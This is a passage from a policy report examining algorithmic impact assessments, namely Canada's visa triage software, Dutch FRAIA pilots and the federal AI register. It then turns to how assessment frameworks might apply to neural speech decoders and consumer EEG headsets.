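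IRCC tries to meet the first condition by keeping the sorting rules and the software's analysis from officers. But officers who have to assess an applicant's eligibility can usually guess that the software didn't approve it. The department evidently recognises the risk, because it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It also sends some files for full review despite an automatic approval, which may help as long as officers can't tell these files from the others.

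Some lawyers doubt that this is enough. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers who see a high-risk flag are more likely to look for reasons to refuse. She cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application. But in thousands of cases, she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times. Officers may rarely see such flags, or the flags may not be recorded in the notes, and applicants cannot find out which.

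### What the peer reviewers examined

A Level II system needs a review by at least one expert. IRCC published a review by the National Research Council, a federal research organisation, whose reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". The models are decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. In a simplified tree, the first question might be whether Canada has approved the applicant before. If so, the next might be whether the applicant left on time. Anyone who can see the tree can follow an application from the first question to the result, and the reviewers praised this transparency.

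The reviewers also considered how the department had trained the models. Refusals were a relatively small share of the cases. If one application in ten ended in refusal, a model that always predicted approval would be right 90 per cent of the time but useless for finding complex cases. The department addressed this by under-sampling, or leaving out some of the more common cases so that the rarer ones carry more weight in training. The reviewers endorsed retraining the models every three months and advised the department to monitor the settings it used.

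Their main suggestion was to try more complex methods, such as random forests, which combine the results of many trees. These can be more accurate but are harder to explain, so IRCC kept the simple trees. This was a sensible choice for a system that affects people's applications, although so far it has mostly benefited officials and reviewers, who can see the trees.

A model can be unfair even if people can read its rules. The models apparently learned from past approvals and refusals. If officers had been too strict with applicants from one region, a decision tree could learn a rule that classes similar people's applications as complex. IRCC says its experts check the rules for discriminatory effects. They would easily spot a rule based on nationality, but might miss one based on previous visits to Canada, which could have much the same effect on people from countries with high refusal rates.

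A bigger problem is that the National Research Council wrote the review in 2018. The Government of Canada warns on the assessment's web page that the review doesn't cover everything in the 2019 directive. It also predates the 2022 updates and the third model, so it can't have covered the software that now sorts applications from Nigeria or Brazil. The reviewers couldn't check the department's answers either, because the department published them in January 2022. In its guidance, the Government of Canada (2025) now expects reviewers to check these answers.

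IRCC has published more about some newer tools. When it introduced software for one type of work permit in late 2023, it released the assessment along with a peer review and an analysis of effects on different groups.

### What applicants wrote on Reddit

To compare the official account with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts on 23 September 2025 from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. The oldest post was from June 2021. They used a program called BERTopic to sort the posts into 42 groups with similar content. Only three groups, containing roughly 160 posts (about 5 per cent), were directly about temporary resident visas. The researchers read these posts closely, labelled recurring themes such as "guessing approval thresholds", and combined the labels into broader categories.

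In the first group of posts, people tried to work out why officers had refused them and how to improve their next application. One person's friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the refusal letter called his finances insufficient. Other users shared advice, such as proving that you own property or have approved leave from your employer.

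The second group was about waiting. Users compared the official processing times with their own, and some had a deadline. One pregnant user wanted her parents in Canada for the birth. Officers had already refused her parents once, and she feared a second refusal would hurt their chances later. In the third group, people asked about strategy, such as whether an American visa would speed things up or whether a family should apply together.

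Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between the official documents and these accounts.

The first concerns knowledge. Reviewers could inspect the decision trees, while applicants tried to reconstruct the criteria from strangers' results. Das and colleagues point out that people with common circumstances get more useful advice this way than people with unusual ones. Bad guesses can also lead applicants to describe their circumstances misleadingly, which gives officers more to verify and may delay others. If the department explained how it judges whether an applicant has enough money, honest applicants would have less reason to guess.

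Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) presents the system as applying the same rules to everyone, but applicants suspect that their passport, visa office or travel history affects how it treats them. In its assessment, IRCC mentioned testing for gender bias but gave little attention to nationality or wealth. This is a serious gap in the assessment of a visa system, whether or not the models are biased.

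Das and colleagues call the third temporal-relational. Officials classed the effects as moderate and reversible, but applicants described delays that disrupted weddings, jobs and care during pregnancy. Reversing a refusal in December would not help the pregnant user who needed her parents in November. The questionnaire already has questions about how long effects last and whether they are reversible, so the department could have taken such losses into account without changing the form.

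It is unclear whether the software causes these losses, because applicants also waited for visas before 2018. The software may free officers to handle other cases sooner by processing simple ones quickly, or officers may clear the simple cases first and leave the others waiting longer. To find out, researchers would need to compare waiting times for similar applications with and without the software, which they can't do from Reddit posts.

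The study has other limits. Posts that users or moderators had deleted were missing, and Das and colleagues don't treat the remaining ones as representative of public opinion. People who got their visas quickly have little reason to post, and those who did post seldom knew whether the software had affected their applications. In choosing groups to study, the researchers paid particular attention to experiences missing from the official documents, which made them more likely to find gaps than agreement. The posts are weak evidence about what the software does, though they are good evidence that applicants don't understand how officials decide.

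Das and colleagues also propose adding a fourth standard to ADMAPS, a framework for analysing public-sector algorithms by their bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. The visa system can look accountable by the existing three. The fourth, transnational asymmetry, covers systems that one government runs but that affect people in other countries. An applicant in Kuwait can't vote in Canada and may find it hard to bring a case there, so safeguards that work for residents may be of little use abroad.

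IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers assess applications "fairly and consistently" regardless of country, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider. Those reasons concern the officer's decision, however, and the lawyer Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. She also said that their records contain no simple note of whether the software played a part. The department could easily add one.

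Comparing outcomes would be a better test of fairness. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigating study permits found that approval rates for French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27 per cent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. By 2023 the rate was 34 per cent, against 38 per cent for English-speaking Africans. New Canadian Media found no comparable independent review of the visa software. Without one, there is little evidence for either the department's assessment of "little to no impact" or its critics' suspicions.

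### Fifteen Dutch pilots

The Dutch pilots provide better evidence about the assessment process than about its results. In 2023 the interior ministry had Utrecht University and the government's IT specialists guide organisations through FRAIA, the Dutch method based on group discussion. The 15 pilots involved seven municipalities (one of them twice), two provinces, the tax administration, the education inspectorate, the military police and others. One pilot, on generative AI, was unfinished when Straatman and colleagues reported in June 2024.

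The organisers had trouble finding participants. They first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, and they still had difficulty after opening the pilots to other bodies. Some interested organisations had no staff available until the following year. Others found a suitable algorithm but couldn't get their colleagues' support for assessing it.

The pilots generally kept to FRAIA's five hours of discussion, usually over two or three days, plus an hour for preparation and evaluation. Between three and twenty people attended each session, but Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight. With a group of that size, the discussions take 20 to 40 hours of staff time, not counting the two or three facilitators or the work between sessions.

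Five hours was plenty for many teams, but in several cases it was too short to examine the algorithm's full impact. According to the IT specialists' intake form, the pilot would not produce a complete, in-depth assessment. A thorough FRAIA for a complicated system would therefore take longer. Companies that had built the algorithms were especially helpful with technical questions, but several said they would have to charge their clients for the time.

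Participants had difficulty with several parts of the process:

- They couldn't always tell whether a piece of technology counted as an algorithm, or whether it affected fundamental rights enough to need a FRAIA.
- They interpreted some questions differently and didn't know when an answer was good enough.
- They needed help to judge how severely an algorithm affected a right.
- They often repeated work from their data protection assessments.
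- They struggled to find times when everyone could attend, and some people who came didn't know why they were there.

The first difficulty led organisations to ask for a short preliminary check, so that they wouldn't spend five hours on a harmless program. But a team can misjudge a system in a short check too. Some participants suggested doing the rights section first and stopping if they found no problem. Straatman and colleagues advised against this because the sections depend on one another. For example, a team that hasn't yet discussed the data may not realise that the algorithm could discriminate.

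Participants who had been sceptical were pleasantly surprised, according to Straatman and colleagues. They valued hearing from colleagues in other fields and better understood why rights mattered. In some pilots, teams found no effect on fundamental rights but discovered ethical problems so serious that they had to take the case back to the people responsible. One organisation said the process had exposed problems it needed to act on, including some outside the project.

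These are signs that the discussions worked, but Straatman and colleagues don't describe any algorithm that an organisation changed or dropped as a result. Nearly all the algorithms were already developed or in use, when changes are hardest to make. The university didn't normally have access to the completed documents, so it could report what people thought of the process but not what later happened to their systems.

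The positive feedback should also be discounted somewhat. The organisations had volunteered, and they chose their own algorithms, which made them less likely to bring a very risky or controversial one. Utrecht University had designed FRAIA and was helping to evaluate it. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems. The pilots also can't rule out that an organisation forced to do a FRAIA might spend the same five hours writing acceptable answers.

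Some participants planned to train their own staff, while others still wanted outside help. Straatman and colleagues suggest a shared pool of facilitators for small public bodies, which may need only an occasional FRAIA. An outside facilitator can also ask basic questions that the team has stopped asking, and has no stake in getting the algorithm approved.

### How many Canadian systems have an assessment

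Canadian departments were slow to start publishing. By February 2021, about two years after the government introduced the directive, the portal had only one assessment, from the Treasury Board, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 in August 2024. Nearly half of the published assessments were for systems at IRCC, as Kaye noted that year, so what is known about Canada's assessments is largely about that one department.

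Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists IRCC's tools and states whether each has an assessment. Five of them show how the rules work in practice:

| Tool | What it does | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas visitor visas | Approves eligibility in routine cases | Completed |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Makes the final approval decision in some cases | Completed |
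| Electronic travel authorisation | Makes the final approval decision in some cases | Not required, because the tool is older than the duty |
| Study permit triage | Assigns applications to officers | Not required, because it neither decides nor recommends |
| Spreadsheet for officers | Collects application information in one place | In progress |

The electronic travel authorisation can approve a traveller without an officer, which gives it more power than the visa software, yet nobody has had to assess it. Exempting old systems is convenient when a law is new, but it leaves out those that officials designed before anyone asked them to consider these risks.

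The exemption for study permits is more debatable. The department reasons that a tool needs no assessment if it doesn't make or recommend a decision about a client. The directive's definition is broader and includes technology that "assists" an official's judgement. The exemption makes sense if the tool only divides the work evenly, but if it sends certain applications to officers who refuse more often, it affects the outcome without recommending anything. Study permits are also where the parliamentary committee found signs of racial bias, so an assessment would be worth the effort even if the directive doesn't require one.

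The last tool in the table fits the description of Chinook, an Excel-based program that IRCC has used since 2018 to show officers a simplified view of an application. Lawyers complained that some officers relied on these summaries instead of reading the full file, and that the refusals were generic. IRCC replies that Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Both can be true, because a summary that omits a letter from an applicant's employer could change an officer's mind without any AI. The department has started an assessment, which suggests that it now takes this possibility seriously.

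Departments have also published assessments late. IRCC introduced its software for spouses and partners in Canada in spring 2021 but didn't publish the assessment until 5 August, though it may have completed it earlier. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told members of parliament that ArriveCAN, the app for travellers entering Canada during the pandemic, was assessed only once, a year and a half after its introduction. The Open Government Portal dates that assessment to October 2021 and describes it as covering one function, the recognition of proof of vaccination. The delay for that function may therefore have been shorter than the witness suggested, but in that case the rest of the app had no published assessment.

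IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for parliament's immigration committee, lists seven assessments published between August 2021 and September 2023. All seven systems are at Level II. They include the visa software, a tool that approves sponsors of refugees, and a tool that uses patterns in confirmed fraud to identify new applications that need more checks. The possible harms are quite different. A mistake by the sponsorship tool might let an unsuitable sponsor through, while a mistake by the fraud tool could bring an honest applicant under suspicion.

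One explanation is that the department designs its tools cautiously, for instance by never letting them refuse anyone, so their risks really are similar. Another is that Level II is so broad, covering about a quarter of the scale, that it hides large differences. The level matters most for the Ukraine tool, which can give final approval by itself. At Level III, the directive would have required a human to make that decision.

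### Why 409 systems don't need 409 assessments

Canada's AI register of November 2025 contains 409 systems, about nineteen for every assessment published by August 2024. It would be easy to conclude that departments have ignored the directive in most cases. But the two numbers count different things, and they should differ even if every department complies:

- The register includes software, such as translation and office tools, that plays no part in administrative decisions.
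- It also includes systems at an early stage of development, whose assessments departments don't have to publish yet.
- Some systems, such as the electronic travel authorisation, are older than the duty to assess.
- One assessment can cover several models, as with the three for visas.
- Some assessments cover software without AI. Of IRCC's seven, three did, and an AI register might reasonably leave such software out.
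- The assessment count is also more than a year older than the register.

*Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of the register that shares some authors with the visa study, found that departments use 86 per cent of the systems internally. That leaves about 57 others, but 57 should not be taken as the number of assessments that ought to exist. Visa officers are also internal users, and their software affects people all over the world. Some of the 57 may be chatbots that answer questions and make no decisions.

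To measure compliance, someone would have to check which systems in the register contribute to administrative decisions, when each went into production, and whether an assessment covers it. Departments could make this much easier by including the impact level and a link to the assessment in every entry. If no assessment is necessary, they could give the reason, as IRCC already does on its list.

Das and colleagues read the register's entries to see how departments describe their systems. The entries give details such as a system's capabilities, data sources and developer, but include little about how much freedom staff have to disagree with the software, what training they receive, or how they deal with uncertain results. The researchers argue that this makes AI look like a reliable tool instead of something that makes decisions people might want to contest. A refused applicant who finds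 the visa software in the register could learn its purpose, but not whether an officer had the time and authority to question it.

The study examined only descriptions of the systems, and a department may train its staff well but have no place on the form to mention it. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements through discussion without calculating how often they agreed. The register is also a first attempt. The OECD notes that the government assembled it from existing sources, including impact assessments and answers to information requests, and released it to gather feedback. Some of the gaps probably exist because officials wrote those documents for other purposes.

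### Whether the answers are right and systems change

There is much less evidence on how accurate the assessments are than on how many exist. Readers can catch contradictions within a document, but they can't check most answers without access to the system. Das and colleagues compared IRCC's answers about visas with applicants' accounts, not with the department's data. They note that the many yes-or-no questions leave little room for explanation.

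A written safeguard can also fail in practice. IRCC doesn't allow officers to use generative AI in decisions on applications. But according to New Canadian Media, the *Toronto Star* reported in March 2026 that IRCC had refused a permanent residence applicant after a review assisted by generative AI included invented details of her job. This case didn't involve the visa software, and one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

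There is even less evidence that assessments change systems. IRCC considered the reviewers' suggestion to use more complex models but kept its existing ones. The Dutch teams listed actions to take, but nobody has published what they did. Although San José changed its plans, Young and Kneese gave more credit to a newspaper article than to their own assessment. Assessments may still have an effect, since a team that drops a risky feature halfway through its assessment may never mention it in public. The most successful cases could therefore be the hardest to find.

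Canadian departments already record their answers from the design phase. If they published these alongside their final answers, readers could see, for instance, that a department had first planned to let software refuse applications and later left refusals to officers. The assessment might not have caused the change, but a journalist or an applicant's lawyer could ask the department why it changed its answer.

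## Neural decoding devices and the assessments written for them

Neural decoding devices use an algorithm to infer a movement, a word or a mental state from brain activity, whereas the software in Canada's published assessments works on forms and records that people knowingly handed over. Surgeons have implanted such devices in people who can't speak or move, and anyone can buy a headset that supposedly measures concentration. Several researchers have proposed impact assessments for this field, and UNESCO has promised another.

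### How an implant turns brain activity into sentences

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. A woman with the disease may lose her speech but still know exactly what she wants to say, and her brain remains active in characteristic ways when she tries to say it. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, review the decoders that could give people like her a voice. A typical one works like this:

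1. Recording. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, often in areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. A classic implant has up to 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's N1 has 1,024.
2. Feature extraction. A computer reduces the raw signals to a smaller set of useful numbers, such as how often the neurons near each electrode fire.
3. Training. The woman tries to say sentences that appear on a screen, and a machine-learning model learns which patterns in her brain go with which speech sounds.
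4. Decoding. When she tries to say something of her own, the model estimates the most probable sounds, and a language model turns them into words.
5. Output. The words appear as text, or a synthetic voice or an animated face speaks them. She notices mistakes and may change how she tries to speak, so she adapts to the decoder as well.
6. Recalibration. The signals drift as tissue forms around the electrodes and as her tiredness or medication changes. Engineers update the model with new practice sentences or with its own most reliable recent outputs.

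Decoders need the language model because the estimated sounds contain many mistakes. In a simplified version of the calculation, the software chooses the words W with the highest value of

P(signals | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how well the words fit the brain signals, and the second is how probable the words are in ordinary language. Suppose the woman tries to say "Bring me the pill". Her signals fit "pill" better than "bill", by 0.5 to 0.4, but "bill" is three times as probable in the language model. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.5 for "pill" and 1.2 for "bill", so the screen shows "Bring me the bill". A nurse who reads this fluent sentence has no reason to suspect a mistake.

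Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore want developers to report how much of the output depends on the language model, and want decoders to show when a word is uncertain. The language model does help on average, though. In one system they list, rescoring the possible sentences reduced the word error rate from 25.6 to 19.4 per cent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words, as a percentage of the words the person meant to say.

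Newer systems perform better. One decoder with electrodes on the surface of the brain produced 47.5 to 90.9 words a minute, with a delay of less than a second, for a person silently trying to speak. Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute. Another team trained a model on data from six people with ALS or stroke, and it made about half as many errors as models trained on one person each. For a new user, its word error rate was below 7 per cent after fewer than 200 practice sentences. A third system produces speech sounds directly, with a processing delay of 10 milliseconds, and its output could be matched to the right transcript 94.3 per cent of the time.

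These results don't show which decoder is best, because they come from very few people, who mostly worked through prompted sentences with vocabularies of different sizes. Tests on stored recordings can also overstate how well a decoder will work in conversation. The word error rate weights all mistakes equally, so writing "pills" for "pill" counts the same as writing "bill".

### What a headset can estimate

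Consumer headsets use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. This avoids surgery, but it is hard to tell where in the brain a signal came from, and blinks and muscle movements interfere with the recording. Software filters out some of this interference, typically measures signal strength in certain frequency bands, and converts the result into something like an attention score from 0 to 100. *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (Andrew, 2025) notes that manufacturers claim such headsets help with meditation, focus and "brain training".

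For communication, EEG lags far behind implants, even in the laboratory. Some researchers report decoding unrestricted text from EEG, but Khajehnejad and colleagues call these results disputed, because the apparent success may come from the language model or from text the software had memorised.

A headset's mistakes are also harder to find. The woman with the implant knows what she meant to say and can correct what appears on the screen. A headset wearer who gets an attention score of 43 has no exact figure to compare it with. The manufacturer can compare scores with people's performance on a task, but a person may do an easy task well while thinking about something else. If an employer sees the score, the wearer may have to dispute it without any way to prove it wrong.

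Ienca and Malgieri (2022), in *Mental data protection and the GDPR*, distinguish between detecting a mental state and decoding its content. Software might detect that someone is afraid but not what they fear. They wrote that decoding content was not yet possible, which is still largely true of consumer headsets. But implants now recover whole sentences that people are trying to say, and researchers have begun to decode inner speech, the words people think without trying to say them.

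A speech decoder could reveal something its user wanted to keep private. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend that decoding run only when the user intends to communicate, for instance after a deliberate "push-to-talk" signal. They also recommend a confirmation step for uncertain or important messages.

### The checks that already exist

In the United States, brain implants are medical devices. Before an early trial, a company typically needs an Investigational Device Exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets it test the device on people but not sell it. FDA guidance covers topics such as material safety, electromagnetic interference, ease of use and risk analysis. The agency has recently cleared trials of devices to restore speech.

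Recalibration complicates this kind of review, because a decoder that keeps learning soon differs from the version the regulator examined. Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may at first prefer fixed software versions and predefined recalibration procedures. This would make the device easier to regulate, but the user would face more errors between sessions or have to practise more.

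Whether a headset counts as a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer says it is for. A company that promises to treat attention deficit disorder will normally need to satisfy a medical regulator, but one that promises "better focus" can avoid medical review and may not have to show a regulator that the headset's focus score measures focus.

Trials of implants also need approval from a research ethics committee, which weighs the risks to participants and checks that they understand what they are agreeing to. But the committee reviews the study, not the products that may follow from it. Under American federal rules, committees should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Ienca and Malgieri give the example of Facebook, which funded medical research on speech decoders and also planned a device that would let customers type with their brain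 activity. A company that only sells headsets isn't running a study, so an ethics committee may never consider the risks to its customers.

Data protection law covers both devices, but the GDPR has stricter rules for certain categories of data, including data about health, religious beliefs, political opinions and sexuality. An ALS patient's recordings clearly concern her health. Ienca and Malgieri interpret "health" broadly enough to include signs that a mind is working normally, but they think data about concentration or general wellbeing from a consumer device will usually fall outside these categories.

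The headset company still needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. But Ienca and Malgieri point out that users rarely read the terms of service, which tend to explain little about what happens to the data later. A person might agree to have their concentration tracked, and the company might then use the results to target advertisements. The GDPR restricts such changes of purpose, but wearers can only challenge a change they know about.

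Some legislators have written separate rules for neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect mental privacy and integrity, and Colorado classified neural data as sensitive in its privacy law in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata the new epicenter of data protection*. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* reports that by November 2025, four American states had passed such laws and Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced a federal bill, the Mind Act. These laws can still leave gaps. As passed, Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so a company that only estimates attention could argue that the law doesn't apply.

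Experts disagree about whether new rights are needed. At a 2025 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, Damian Eke of the University of Nottingham argued that existing laws don't deal adequately with neural data, which the GDPR covers only implicitly. Petra Zandonella of the University of Graz replied that the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights is already broad enough. She may well be right about the principle, but the convention binds governments, so a person who buys a headset still depends on more specific laws to restrain the company that sold it.

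### An assessment for mental data

Ienca and Malgieri want organisations to carry out a Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment. They define mental data as any data from which someone can infer a person's mental states, whether or not it comes from the brain. This includes voice recordings that a phone app uses to estimate mood, but excludes brain scans that show only anatomy. They prefer this category to "neural data" because an inference about a person's mood can have the same consequences whether it comes from a headset or a phone.

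Ienca and Malgieri give two main reasons for treating mental data with special care. The mind is closely tied to identity and personal autonomy, and mental data may reveal thoughts or intentions that a person has never expressed. They cite Anna Wexler, who criticizes treating neural data as especially sensitive and points to the limited accuracy of current devices. They reply that even a rough inference, without any detail about what someone is thinking, can be sensitive.

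Inaccuracy can also cause harm. If a headset wrongly rates a truck driver as inattentive and the employer believes the rating, the driver could lose work even though the device has revealed nothing about the driver's mind. An assessor would therefore have to consider how people might act on wrong readings, as well as what an accurate device could expose.

The GDPR requires an assessment in three cases, but a headset can fall outside all of them. Its app may make no important decision about the wearer, the data may not belong to a specially protected category, and nobody is monitoring a public place. Ienca and Malgieri therefore rely on a longer list of warning signs from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators. The list includes scoring people, monitoring them systematically, using innovative technology, and processing data about vulnerable people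 such as patients or employees. On their reading, any two of these signs make an assessment compulsory. A headset that tracks attention all day would have at least two, systematic monitoring and innovative technology.

The organisation would then follow the usual steps of a data protection impact assessment, from describing the processing to proposing safeguards. For mental data, it would also have to explain the logic of the technology, consider risks such as manipulation, discrimination and lost opportunities, and, if necessary, audit the software or change the algorithm.

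Ienca and Malgieri's assessment has a new name, but little in its procedure is new. They add an argument that companies processing mental data will nearly always have to carry one out. They don't supply questions about the mind, such as whether a recording could later reveal more than the wearer agreed to share. The assessment produces no score, and they report no case in which an organisation has used it.

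The proposal is easy to adopt because it needs no new law and regulators already know the procedure. But a company could complete the assessment using a general template and write mostly about passwords and encryption. The assessment would need specific questions to make the company consider, for example, whether employees could refuse to wear a headset.

### Two tools that score organisations

Other researchers started from a list of principles for neurotechnology, the general name for devices that record or influence the nervous system. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a recommendation with nine principles:

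- promote responsible innovation
- give priority to assessing safety
- promote inclusivity
- foster scientific collaboration
- enable public deliberation
- strengthen oversight and advisory bodies
- safeguard personal brain data and other information
- promote stewardship and trust in the public and private sectors
- anticipate and monitor unintended use and misuse.

*Developing a Novel Impact Assessment Tool for Neurotechnologies*, by Kholina, Austin and colleagues at Duke University in North Carolina, describes how to turn these principles into an assessment. They reviewed existing methods, including the British regulator's data protection assessment, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' toolbox for businesses and the American government's framework for managing AI risks. Their own design has three stages.

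In the first stage, assessors compare the uses of a device with what the people concerned expect from it, identify the groups it will affect most, and conduct surveys and interviews. The organisation can answer the surveys itself, or outsiders can investigate. In the second stage, the organisation or a panel of experts rates how well prepared the organisation is in each area on a Likert scale (ordered answers, such as 1 to 5). The assessors then weight the ratings according to the OECD's goals. In the final stage, they recommend ways to reduce particular risks and show the results on a colour-coded dashboard.

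The ratings measure the organisation's conformity, not the risk of its device. Kholina and colleagues also suggest cost-benefit analysis and health measures such as the quality-adjusted life year, which combines how long people live with how healthy they are. These measure results instead of preparedness, so adding them to the same index would make its total hard to interpret. A high score for an implant that greatly improves patients' lives could offset a low score for the company's careless handling of their recordings.

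Kholina and colleagues presented their design on a poster, which describes the types of method but contains no finished questionnaire or set of weights and no report of the tool being used.

A more complete tool comes from a master's project at OCAD University in Toronto. In *Towards Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology*, Jeemon (2025) interviewed eight experts in fields such as neuroethics, privacy and health policy, who wanted a practical way for regulators to check whether companies were following the many published principles. The first version was a yes-or-no checklist. The experts found it clear, but it did not distinguish a company that had just begun training its staff from one that had done so for years.

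The finished Responsible Neurotechnology Evaluation Tool has 24 statements, six in each of four areas: governance, users, data and technology. For each statement, the regulator chooses one of five levels:

| Level | What the company has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | No action and no plan |
| 1 | A plan, but no action |
| 2 | Some action, but not consistently |
| 3 | Consistent action that it does not formally measure or document |
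| 4 | Consistent action that it measures and documents well |

A low level in one area limits the company's overall level. Suppose a headset company reaches Level 4 in governance, users and technology but only Level 1 in data. Its average of 3.25 would look respectable, but Jeemon's rule prevents the three good areas from making up for the poor protection of brain data. The explanation of the rule does not specify how the six statements within an area combine, so a serious failure on one could still be hidden when they are combined.

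Some of the statements are easier to check than others. A regulator can establish whether independent auditors have examined a company's products. Deciding whether a company develops AI "in an equitable and responsible manner" is much harder. That statement repeats the principle without specifying what would count as evidence, so two regulators could easily give the same company different levels.

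Like the Duke ratings, these levels are conformity scores. They apply to a whole company, so a manufacturer of both a brain implant and a meditation headband would get one level for two very different products. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on measurement and documentation, which helps regulators who need evidence but may favour large companies with the staff to produce it.

Regulators and other experts commented on drafts of the tool, and Jeemon tested how easy it was to use. However, the project has not documented any regulator using it to evaluate a company. Jeemon recommends a pilot with a body such as Health Canada and more involvement from people who use neurotechnology. Their absence from the early research is a weakness, because someone who depends on a decoder might add a statement about what happens to users if the manufacturer stops supporting it.

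### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It isn't legally binding, but it gives governments a common standard for their own laws. Under the Recommendation, states should set up ways to evaluate the potential effects of different neurotechnologies throughout their life cycle, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. UN News (2025) likewise reports that it advises states to assess the impact on human rights and privacy.

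The draft that negotiators agreed on in May 2025 was more specific. It called for "regular, comprehensive human rights impact assessments" of any neurotechnology that states develop, use, sell or buy, as quoted in The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025). This would include a public hospital's implants and a headset that a state school buys for its pupils. For products that private companies sell to consumers, the draft called more generally for rules to protect people's rights.

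The Recommendation also contains standards that an assessor could turn into questions. A January 2026 brochure from the British, Canadian and German national commissions for UNESCO sets out several of them:

- Employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding together with them. Each worker must actively agree to take part and can withdraw at any time.
- Employers may not use workers' data for purposes that the workers haven't agreed to, or collect it outside working hours.
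- Healthy children should not use neurotechnology merely to improve their performance.
- Consumer devices such as earbuds with neural sensors should have a simple way to opt out.

These standards are much more concrete than "respect autonomy". If a haulage company wants drivers to wear headbands that detect fatigue, an assessor can check whether drivers who refuse still get the same shifts. The Recommendation also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone could use it to infer a mental state, so, as with Ienca and Malgieri's definition, a company can't avoid the standards by replacing the headband with a camera.

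UNESCO has said it will help governments with an Ethical Impact Assessment for neurotechnology, as it already does for AI. The May draft described a method for assessing a device throughout its life, based on scientific research and human rights law, along with training for officials. UNESCO had still only promised the method when states adopted the Recommendation, and the January brochure doesn't mention it. The brochure gives governments rules for employers, schools and manufacturers, but no questionnaire, scale or procedure for deciding whether a particular device complies.

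## How far the methods carry over to neural decoding

Until UNESCO publishes its method, an organisation that wants to assess a neural decoding device could borrow one made for other software. Canada's questionnaire is a good candidate because its questions are public and specific. The following test is an invented illustration, not a published assessment, and it uses two devices:

- A public hospital gives a woman with ALS an implant that turns her attempts to speak into text and a synthetic voice.
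- A transport company requires its drivers to wear EEG headsets that estimate their attention. Supervisors see the scores and can take a driver off a shift.

### Two devices and six areas of risk

The table sorts examples of the questionnaire's risk questions by how well they fit the two devices.

| Area | Works as it stands | Needs rewording | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny; groups served | Reasons for automating | – |
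| System | Who developed and configured it | Whether it keeps learning | – |
| Algorithm | Trade secrecy | Ease of explanation; use of protected characteristics | – |
| Decision | – | Type of decision (headset) | Type of decision (implant) |
| Impact | Effects on health, income and dignity | Reversibility; people wrongly included or overlooked | – |
| Data | Personal information; links to other IT systems | Whether the training data represents the people served | – |

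The question about reasons for automating is written for software that takes over work someone already does. It roughly fits the headset, since a supervisor could watch for tired drivers instead. But the implant replaces no official, so a better question is how well the woman can communicate without it, which can be measured precisely. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. He averaged 56 words a minute with it, compared with fewer than seven using his earlier methods, an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse.

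The system question about learning should cover the user as well as the software, because both change. The algorithm questions also cover explanation, and users of the two devices need different kinds. A driver who loses a shift needs to know what lowered the score. A woman in mid-conversation has no time to read why the decoder chose "bill" instead of "pill", but she needs to see which words are uncertain. Neither device has to record anyone's age or sex, yet both may work worse for some groups, so the assessor should ask about results as well as inputs.

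The impact question about people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks adapts well to the implant. It becomes a question about words that appear when the woman isn't trying to speak, and about attempts that the decoder misses. The question about representative training data has to be asked separately about the brain recordings and the language model. Recordings from the woman's own brain represent her well, but the language model learned from other people's sentences.

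Only the question about the type of decision makes no sense for the implant, and it carries just 8 of the 169 risk points. The hospital could therefore answer nearly all of the questionnaire usefully. However, it would have no duty to do so, because the questionnaire is mandatory only for Canadian departments whose software takes part in an administrative decision. The headset does lead to decisions about people, but an employer makes them, so the questionnaire would need a separate category for them.

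The duties that follow from the score also mean different things for the two devices. At Level III, a human has to make the final decision. That would be the supervisor for the headset, but for the implant it could only be the woman using it. The duty would then amount to giving her a button to confirm a sentence before the synthetic voice speaks it.

### Checking for bias with very few users

Much of an assessor's routine work, such as checking the data, comparing results across groups and repeating the assessment after changes, would be useful for both devices. Research on bias in speech decoders shows why this work is important and difficult.

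A visa office can compare refusal rates among thousands of applicants, but Card and colleagues had one participant, and *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports on four. These samples are too small to show whether decoders make more mistakes for women or for older people. The participants also aren't typical patients because, as Khajehnejad and colleagues point out, they must qualify for surgery, have access to specialists and tolerate long studies.

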